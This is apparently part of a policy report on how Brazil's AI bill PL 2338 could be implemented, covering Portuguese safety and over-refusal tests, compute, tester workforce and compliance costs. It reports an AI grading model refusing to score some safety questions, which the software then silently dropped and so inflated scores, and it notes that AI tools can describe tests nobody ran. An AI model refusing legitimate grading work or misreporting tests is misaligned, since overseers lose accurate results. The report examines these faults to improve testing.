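Most Portuguese-language tests measure ability. *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on over 40 tasks in Portuguese and compared the results with those on similar tasks in English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) released a family of open models for Portuguese along with Portuguese test sets, and advised users to run their own tests in their field before relying on the models.

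Safety tests in Portuguese are scarcer. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a public ranking of models in Portuguese, reports no known Portuguese test of safeguards, so its team translated 939 requests into European rather than Brazilian Portuguese.

The best Brazilian example of AI safety testing comes from the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a federal research laboratory in Petrópolis. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) compared their own small model with four others on 218 prompts that test safety and 184 that test over-refusal, which is when a model turns down harmless requests. Testers need both sets because a model could pass the safety prompts by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

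The laboratory's earlier tests had used only 16 and 34 prompts. The table shows why that was too few, using scores of roughly 94% and 75%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, which the LNCC team also used.

| Number of prompts | Range for a model that scores 94% | Range for a model that scores 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72% to 99% | 51% to 90% |
| 218 | 90% to 96% | 69% to 80% |

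With 16 prompts, the ranges overlap heavily, so the better score could easily be luck. With 218 prompts, the range for the LNCC's new model was entirely above every rival's range. It started at 94.1%, which is consistent with 212 safe answers out of 218. The laboratory evaluated its own model, but it published the code and raw data so that others can recalculate everything.

Menezes and colleagues also found a fault that a regulator could easily miss. They used another AI model to grade answers, which is common because it is much cheaper than paying people. In one test, the grading model refused to score two of the six safety questions, apparently because the questions set off its own safeguards. The software then left those questions out without a warning. A model that did well on the other four questions and badly on those two would score 100% instead of 67%. The team had to correct eight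 earlier reports.

Test results also depend on how the tester words the prompt. The laboratory trained its model to expect one fixed Portuguese introduction before each request. When the team used formats designed for other chatbots, an early version lost track of the subject and answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. A tester who didn't know about the format would have measured the effect of the wrong introduction. PL 2338's duty to give other companies proper instructions would help, as long as regulators receive them too.

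### Whether tests in English miss failures in Portuguese

Several studies have found that safeguards work less well outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government bodies from several countries, including AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The bodies ran two open models in ten languages and had human graders check the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

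*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a starker contrast, in which a model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). Those languages included Swahili, Bengali, Tagalog and Yoruba, which have much less text online than Portuguese, so the gap for Portuguese is probably smaller. A machine labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba.

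*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) found that most models strongly favour Brazilian over European Portuguese, because there is more Brazilian text to learn from. Brazilians may therefore get better answers than the Portuguese do, but a safety test written in Lisbon won't exactly match how Brazilians phrase their requests.

However, the most direct evidence on Portuguese comes from *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), which tested how well models resist producing hostile content about different groups. It found almost the same weaknesses in Portuguese as in English, so an English test would have revealed most of them. In both languages, models protected Black and LGBTQIA+ people better than disabled and elderly people.

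These findings are compatible, because a model can have the same weak points in both languages and still fail somewhat more often in one of them. English tests will probably reveal most of a model's general weaknesses but underestimate how often Brazilians run into them, and they will miss any that depend on local usage.

The tools that filter harmful text can fail in the same way. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a short exchange in Brazilian slang in which one person threatens to break the other, who laughs and says "let's go". A widely used moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese version, but its violence score was 0.90 higher for the English translation. Since the second person is laughing, the English score may well be the mistaken one. A developer that tested its filter only in English would not know how it handles Brazilian Portuguese.

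Vij and colleagues concluded that literally translating an English test, though easy, isn't enough, and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. Almeida, Bonas and Santos (2025) went further in *BRoverbs* and built a test from Brazilian proverbs, because translated tests miss regional meaning. A safety test built this way would include scams that use Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and false claims about the country's electronic voting machines.

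Brazil took no part in the joint test, which did not include Portuguese, and it does not appear to have an AI safety institute. Joining the next such test need not take much staff time. The joint test had 699 prompts, so testing two models in Portuguese would produce about 1,400 answers. At three minutes per answer, one person could grade them in 70 hours, and a second could check them in another 70. Kenya took part, so a country doesn't need a large AI industry to contribute.

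### Public computing

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan of 2024 allocates about R$5.8 billion of its R$23 billion to infrastructure and development, and calls for a supercomputer that would rank among the five most powerful in the world. These are planned amounts that depend on several public funds and later budgets, so they show the government's intentions more than its actual spending. The main public supercomputer already in use is Santos Dumont, which the LNCC runs and has expanded with money from Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company.

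Testing needs far less computing than training. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates. The LNCC model has 1.72 billion parameters, and each of its 402 answers was limited to 1,024 tokens, so the whole test took at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could in theory finish in under two seconds, and a single graphics processor could do it in an afternoon.

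A frontier model costs more to test, but Brazil would normally rent access to it rather than run it on a publicly owned machine. If testers gave a model 1,000 long tasks, ten times each, and used a million tokens per attempt, they would use 10 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the test would cost $100,000, which a regulator could afford occasionally.

Public computing would help more with testers' independence. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that makes language models, provided the computing for BRoverbs, and four of the five researchers behind PoETa v2 work there. That doesn't make their results wrong, but a regulator would want testers who didn't need a developer's computers. The AI plan gives about R$100 million to regulation and governance, less than half a percent of the total. Spending some of that on computing time and graders would probably help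 testing more than a much larger share of the supercomputer would.

### Relying on foreign tests

Brazil could leave much of the testing of frontier models to American and British institutes and to the developers themselves. It may have little choice, because a developer that lets the British government examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off has no obligation to give Brazil the same access.

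Published results of foreign tests often leave out details a regulator needs. A developer's system card may report that a model stayed below a dangerous level without describing the tasks or the failures. Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold these, since a list of tasks that a model can almost do could also be useful to terrorists. The developer may also have tested a different version from the one it sells in Brazil. Governments choose tests to address their own concerns, so an American institute is unlikely to check whether a model helps criminals attack Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

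Foreign tests are least useful for finished products. Suppose an American medical chatbot often suggests ibuprofen for fever and aching joints. That is usually reasonable advice in Boston, but during a dengue outbreak in Rio de Janeiro it could kill someone, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in patients with dengue. A test on American patients might not include any dengue cases, so the chatbot could still get an excellent score.

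Evidence on dangerous capabilities is the hardest kind for Brazil to produce alone, and PL 2338 does little to help Brazil obtain it from abroad, because article 30 doesn't require developers to send their test results to anyone. The Chamber could require developers to give the ANPD, in confidence, the safety reports they already send to European or Californian authorities, which would take developers very little extra work.

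## Whether Brazil has the skilled workers the duties need

The number of people needed for the assessments PL 2338 could require seems small relative to Brazil's technology workforce, and much of the work isn't programming. That lowers the risk that nobody will have time to do them, even though Brazilian companies often complain that they can't find enough technology workers. Experienced testers are likely to be much harder to find than other workers.

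### What work the duties create

The most detailed breakdown of this kind of work is in the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the research institute CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. It estimates that a company would need 343 hours, or about 43 eight-hour days, to meet the EU requirements then planned for one high-risk system. The table splits those hours (rounded) by task and suggests who could do each task for the CV-ranking tool.

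| Task | Hours | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the information that users need | 113 | A technical writer, with help from the engineers |
| Checking the training data | 86 | A statistician, and a recruiter who knows how people write CVs |
| Testing accuracy and robustness | 79 | A software tester and a statistician |
| Keeping records and documents | 37 | A junior engineer or compliance officer |
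| Arranging human oversight | 27 | A human resources manager |

Only about half of the hours of work require data skills. The division would be a little different under PL 2338, which requires less testing than European law but requires companies to analyse effects on people's rights. A lawyer would have to decide whether the system is on the high-risk list and what counts as unlawful discrimination. For a system that reads medical scans, a radiologist would have to judge which missed tumours matter most.

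If a regulator orders an audit or a careful customer wants one, the auditor shouldn't depend on the developer for work. Such auditors are hard to find in a small field, because the people who best understand hiring tools probably work, or hope to work, for the companies that make them.

### How many technology workers Brazil has

Brazil had about 2.2 million technology workers in 2025, according to *Relatório Perspectivas do Mercado de Trabalho do Macrossetor TIC* (2026), a report by Brasscom, an association of technology companies. Just under half had formal employment contracts. The rest worked informally or had registered as individual entrepreneurs.

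Universities produced 110,960 technology graduates in 2024, 59% more than in 2022. About 40% of them had studied systems analysis and development, usually a short practical course that probably leaves little time for statistics. About 200,700 technology students graduated in 2023 and 2024 combined, but the technology workforce grew by only 111,100 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. These figures make a general shortage hard to believe, although they don't prove a surplus, because some of the graduates already had technology jobs and others replaced people who left.

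Brasscom now says that Brazil has enough people and enough vacancies. Employers expect more than half of their new posts to be mid-level or above, while 54% of the young people Brasscom surveyed said that getting an interview was the hardest step. Under PL 2338, a recent graduate could keep the records and run a standard test, but the company would also need someone experienced enough to notice that a test sample of 40 job applications is too small.

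Many experienced people have left IT. *Profissionais no mercado de TI* (Campos, 2023), a study for the government research institute Ipea, followed 9,839 people who began their first formal job in a graduate-level IT occupation in 2010. By 2021, 31% were no longer in formal employment, though about a third of them owned a company. Most of those still in formal jobs had moved to management, technician-level work or something outside IT. Average pay for those in formal jobs had more than doubled after inflation, to R$11,760 a month. Campos concludes that the idea of a shortage fits only some of these workers. He can't say why people left, but some might return for well-paid testing work.

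Foreign employers compete for the best of them. At an assumed R$5 to the dollar, R$11,760 a month is about $28,000 a year. An American company could offer a Brazilian working from home twice that, $56,000, and still pay less than half of what a typical American software developer earns. It is hard to tell how many Brazilians accept such offers or emigrate, because the employment records that Campos used don't distinguish programmers who moved abroad from those who stopped working.

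AI specialists are harder to count than programmers because they hold different degrees and have many job titles. *Pesquisa TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), a telephone survey of 4,174 companies by Cetic.br, a research centre linked to CGI.br, gives an indirect measure. Among companies that used AI, 80% had bought ready-made systems and about a quarter had systems developed by their own staff. Most companies with duties as deployers would therefore have nobody who had built an AI system.

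Technology companies are also concentrated in the Southeast, which has 55% of them, according to Brasscom's *Inovação, Tecnologias Emergentes e Estratégia Nacional para EPT* (2026), and about 42% of Brazil's population. But Cetic.br's *Empresas que utilizaram tecnologias de inteligência artificial, por tipo de aplicação* (2026) reports that among companies that use AI, 33% in the Northeast use it for recruitment or managing staff, compared with 19% in the Southeast. The regional samples are fairly small, so the true gap could be narrower. A statistician in São Paulo can test a hiring tool for a company in Recife, but would still need someone in Recife who knows how the company hires.

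The national AI plan sets aside about R$1.15 billion, or 5% of its R$23 billion, for training and spreading knowledge of AI. At a hypothetical R$20,000 per person for a good year-long course, the whole amount would train 57,500 people. The number of new testers will be far lower, because the money must also fund teaching schoolchildren and the general public about AI.

The plan would also create work for testers. *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), by the technology policy institute ITS Rio, classed 20 of the plan's 37 immediate projects as probably high risk and noted that the plan has no budget for complying with PL 2338. The institute chose to count doubtful cases as high risk, including a tool that transcribes remote medical appointments, so 20 may be too many. The government would still be looking for the same testers as private companies.

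### How past forecasts of a shortage turned out

Most of the alarming numbers about Brazil's technology workforce come from Brasscom. Its members benefit when the government pays to train workers or lowers payroll taxes, so they have an interest in the problem looking large.

Brasscom's *Formação Educacional e Empregabilidade em TIC* (2019) compared the 70,000 new workers needed each year with 46,000 graduates and forecast a shortfall of 260,000 by 2024. Two years later, the association raised its estimate of demand to 797,000 workers between 2021 and 2025, according to Insper's *Até 2025, o Brasil precisará de mais 797 mil profissionais*. The table compares Brasscom's forecasts with what happened.

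| Year of forecast | What Brasscom expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 46,000 graduates a year | 110,960 graduates in 2024 |
| 2021 | 206,940 new workers needed in 2025 alone | 31,400 more formal jobs in 2025 |
| 2025 | 30,000 to 147,000 more formal jobs from September 2024 to December 2025 | About 23,600 more |
| 2026 | 33,000 more formal jobs in 2026 | Not yet known |

The comparison for 2021 is a little harsh, because Brasscom forecast demand for workers, and employers may want more workers than they can hire. But the 2025 forecast was explicitly for formal jobs, and the result was below even its most pessimistic scenario. Brasscom says the forecast still captured the trend, because including informal workers and individual entrepreneurs brings the increase to 125,400, but that changes what was being forecast after the result was known.

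The newest forecast is for an increase of 33,000 formal jobs, but its 1.1% margin of error applies to all 2.16 million formal jobs, which is about 24,000 either way. The increase could therefore be anything from roughly 10,000 to 57,000.

A related claim, that supply falls 30.2% short of demand, is based on Brasscom's *Relatório Perspectivas do Mercado de Trabalho* (2025), which compared demand for 665,403 workers between 2019 and 2024 with 464,569 graduates. But Brasscom's 2026 report defines demand as the increase in total jobs. If the 2025 report used the same definition, all 665,403 jobs were already filled, and the gap is the number of workers who had not recently graduated from a technology course.

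Politicians have made even stronger claims with such figures. In a hearing that the Senado Federal recorded, a speaker compared average demand for 159,000 workers with 53,000 graduates a year and concluded that only one in three vacancies gets filled. That doesn't follow, because companies can also hire physicists or self-taught programmers, who would be suitable for a lot of testing work.

### How many people the assessments would take

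The estimate below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from Cetic.br's finding that 17% of companies with at least ten workers, or 93,475 companies, used AI in 2025. The formula is:

full-time workers = companies using AI × share with a high-risk use × days per company ÷ 220 working days

The share of AI-using companies with high-risk uses is uncertain. In Cetic.br's survey, 24% of AI-using companies used it for recruitment or managing staff, but that includes harmless uses such as answering questions about holidays and leaves out high-risk uses in health and education. The table therefore uses shares of 5%, 15% and 25%. It also uses three estimates of the time each company needs, which are five days to check how it uses a bought product, 15 days for a more thorough check, and the 43 days from the European study.

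| Days per company | 5% have a high-risk use | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 workers | 320 | 530 |
| 15 | 320 | 960 | 1,600 |
| 43 | 910 | 2,700 | 4,600 |

The highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest, so quoting any one of them alone would be misleading. Even 4,600 people would be only about 0.2% of Brazil's technology workers, and many of them would be lawyers, writers and managers. If 54% of uses were high-risk, as in ITS Rio's count of government projects, 15 days per company would require about 3,400 people.

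The total could be higher, because the estimate assumes one high-risk system per company and leaves out public bodies and businesses with fewer than ten workers. Sebrae's *Transformação Digital nos Pequenos Negócios 2025* (2025), a survey by Brazil's small-business support service, found that eight in ten owners had used some kind of AI, though many may have used only a chatbot for simple tasks. AI use is also growing quickly, from 13% of the companies surveyed by Cetic.br in 2024 to 17% in 2025. If the number of companies doubled and each had three high-risk systems, the middle estimate would rise from 960 to about 5,700 people.

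Developers would need people too, but one developer can serve many customers. If Brazil had 2,000 high-risk products and each took 43 days of work, their developers would need about 390 people.

The timing of assessments could cause more trouble than the total number of workers needed in a year. If every company left its first assessment until the last three months before a deadline, the middle estimate would be about 3,800 people at once instead of 960 over a year. Experienced testers would raise their prices, and some companies would buy poor assessments because no good testers were available. Staggering the deadlines, with the most dangerous uses first, would avoid much of this rush.

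### What an assessment would cost

The European Commission's study costed its 343 hours at €32 each, or €10,977. It added €12,800 a year for an employee to spend a fifth of their time on supervision, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277, or 17% of the €170,000 it assumed the system had cost to develop.

Most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. But companies already do some of this work without a law requiring it, and the researchers expected this to lower the average cost to €18,629 by 2025.

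Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* soon put the cost much higher, at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that the €31 billion figure applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high risk. It also said that the €400,000 was probably the sum of CEPS's own top estimate for a new quality management system (company-wide procedures for keeping products up to standard) and a year's maintenance. An EU official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 was the maximum for a company of 100 people starting from nothing.

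Mueller defended including the quality system, while Commission staff said most AI companies already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both could be right, since a medical device maker will have such procedures and a start-up with six employees probably won't.

| Cost | Who paid for or published the estimate | Amount | Would PL 2338 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
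| Meeting European requirements for one system | European Commission | €29,277, or €18,629 after allowing for existing practice | In part |
| Outside certification of one system | European Commission | €16,800 to €23,000 | No |
| New quality management system | European Commission | €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year | Not expressly |
| Total for a small or medium-sized company | Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 | Mostly not |
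| Yearly operating cost | German AI Association | €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification | Mostly not |

The last figure, from 2025, comes from an industry group and appears in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Most of it pays for certification that Brazil's bill doesn't require. Brazilian opponents of the bill use similar numbers. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) put the cost for a small or medium-sized European company at €50,000 to €500,000, citing only unnamed industry surveys.

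Brazilian estimates are much less detailed. CNI's presentation to the Chamber warned of higher costs without giving a figure. ITS Rio counted duties rather than estimating costs, and found 68 in the bill, compared with 43 in the EU's AI Act. But 14 of the 68 apply only to public bodies and nine only to generative AI, so a private company using a non-generative hiring tool would face at most 45, which it would share with its supplier. The count also gives an impact assessment the same weight as a log entry.

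A speaker from Reglab, a private research centre that works for companies, told the Câmara dos Deputados that the bill would reduce Brazil's GDP by R$21.8 billion. The talk was about copyright and data centres, so the figure isn't evidence about risk testing.

Applying Brazilian wages to the European hours gives a rough cost for Brazil. If a specialist earns the R$11,760 a month that Campos found, and payroll charges bring the employer's cost to twice that, an hour costs about R$147 and 343 hours cost about R$50,000. A fifth of a specialist's time for a year adds R$56,000. The security tests and extra data add R$33,000 at R$6 to the euro, bringing the total to about R$140,000. This is probably too high for PL 2338, which requires less than the European plan did.

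### Whether the costs would drive out small companies

The bill would ease the duties on small firms mostly through separate criteria and simpler assessments. How much these would save depends on rules that regulators have yet to write.

E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM* reports that an e-commerce association warned Congress of "severe barriers" for small businesses. ABES, the software companies' association, accepted that governance rules can benefit small firms but objected to applying them without adjusting for size.

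Whether R$140,000 is a severe barrier depends on the company's revenue and how many customers can share the cost. Brazilian law defines a microenterprise as a business with annual revenue of up to R$360,000, and a small company as one with up to R$4.8 million. The cost would take 39% of the largest microenterprise's revenue, which could easily force it to close, but 3% of the largest small company's. A developer with 50 customers could also recover the cost by charging each one R$2,800.

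A small company that only buys a high-risk product would pay far less. Five days of a specialist's time would cost about R$6,000. Most small companies wouldn't have to pay that. Among companies with 10 to 49 workers, Cetic.br found that 15% used AI, and 21% of those used it for recruitment or managing staff. That is about 3% of all companies that size, and some of their uses won't be high risk.

The fear is therefore greatly exaggerated for small businesses in general, but reasonable for tiny developers of high-risk products. Regulators could give these developers a free template, test code and more time, while still requiring them to test products that might hurt someone. The European Commission warned in 2025 that a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools could significantly raise companies' costs, so publishing the template late would hurt small developers most.

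Evidence that European rules have already held companies back is weak. *What Europe's Regulatory Experiment and Its Impacts Should Mean for Brazil* (2026), by the trade association ACT | The App Association, cites a survey of more than 1,000 small technology firms in which 50% of start-ups in the EU and Britain actively used AI, compared with nearly 65% in the United States. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the EU's high-risk duties haven't started yet. American start-ups also have easier access to investment, which could explain much of the difference.

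The opposite claim also needs better evidence. Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* calls the conflict between regulation and innovation a rhetorical tool of the bill's opponents. For a microenterprise with compliance costs equal to 39% of its revenue, the conflict would be real. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that adding up compliance costs doesn't show whether small firms suffer disproportionately or whether customers end up paying. Finding out would require tracking companies before and after a law takes effect, which no one can yet do for PL 2338.

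### What the growth of data protection work suggests

Brazil has recently had to find workers for a new kind of legal duty. The LGPD, passed in 2018, requires most organisations that control personal data to appoint an *encarregado*, or data protection officer. The job hardly existed in Brazil when the law passed. Lawyers, security specialists and compliance staff learned it, and in 2022 the labour ministry added the job to its official list of occupations.

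Companies had time to prepare, because the ANPD could not impose penalties until August 2021. The ANPD also exempted most small businesses from appointing an officer in 2022, as long as they gave people a way to contact them about their data. PL 2338 could similarly allow time for training and set lighter rules for companies that pose little risk.

Europe had the same experience on a larger scale. In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals forecast that the EU's data protection law would require at least 28,000 data protection officers. By 2019 it estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered one. Organisations did this partly by sharing officers and partly by giving the title to existing employees.

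The comparison with data protection officers is weak because an organisation can appoint one quickly, and the ANPD doesn't require a particular degree or certificate. Many officers could classify systems, organise records and write the parts of an impact assessment that overlap with data protection. But a lawyer who has spent five years on privacy policies would still need training to calculate a confidence interval. Existing officers would therefore help most with the paperwork, which is not where skills are scarcest.

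### How much of the testing AI tools can do

Current AI models can also write and run the code to calculate the selection rates and ranges in the CV-ranking example within minutes, and they can draft the documentation that took up a third of the European hours. If they halved the time needed for a 15-day assessment, the middle estimate would fall from 960 people to 480.

Someone still has to choose the right test. An AI tool asked for the selection rates in 40 applications may calculate them correctly without anyone checking whether 40 is enough. It can also write a convincing description of a test that nobody ran. Companies should keep the data and code behind each result so that someone else can rerun the test.

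AI tools are less dependable at grading other models' answers. In the 2026 joint test by government bodies, AI graders varied in how reliable they were compared with human reviewers, and the LNCC's grading model refused to score answers to some safety questions.

Even an accurate AI grader can give a misleading total. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,400 answers, of which 28 (2%) are unsafe, and the grader judges 95% of both safe and unsafe answers correctly. It would catch about 27 of the unsafe answers but also flag about 69 safe ones. The company would then report that nearly 7% of the answers were unsafe, more than three times the true rate.

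The same grader would be very useful for choosing which answers people should check. At three minutes an answer, a person would need 70 hours to grade all 1,400 but less than five to check the 95 or so that the grader flagged. People would also have to grade a random sample of the answers it didn't flag, so that the company could estimate how many unsafe ones it had missed.
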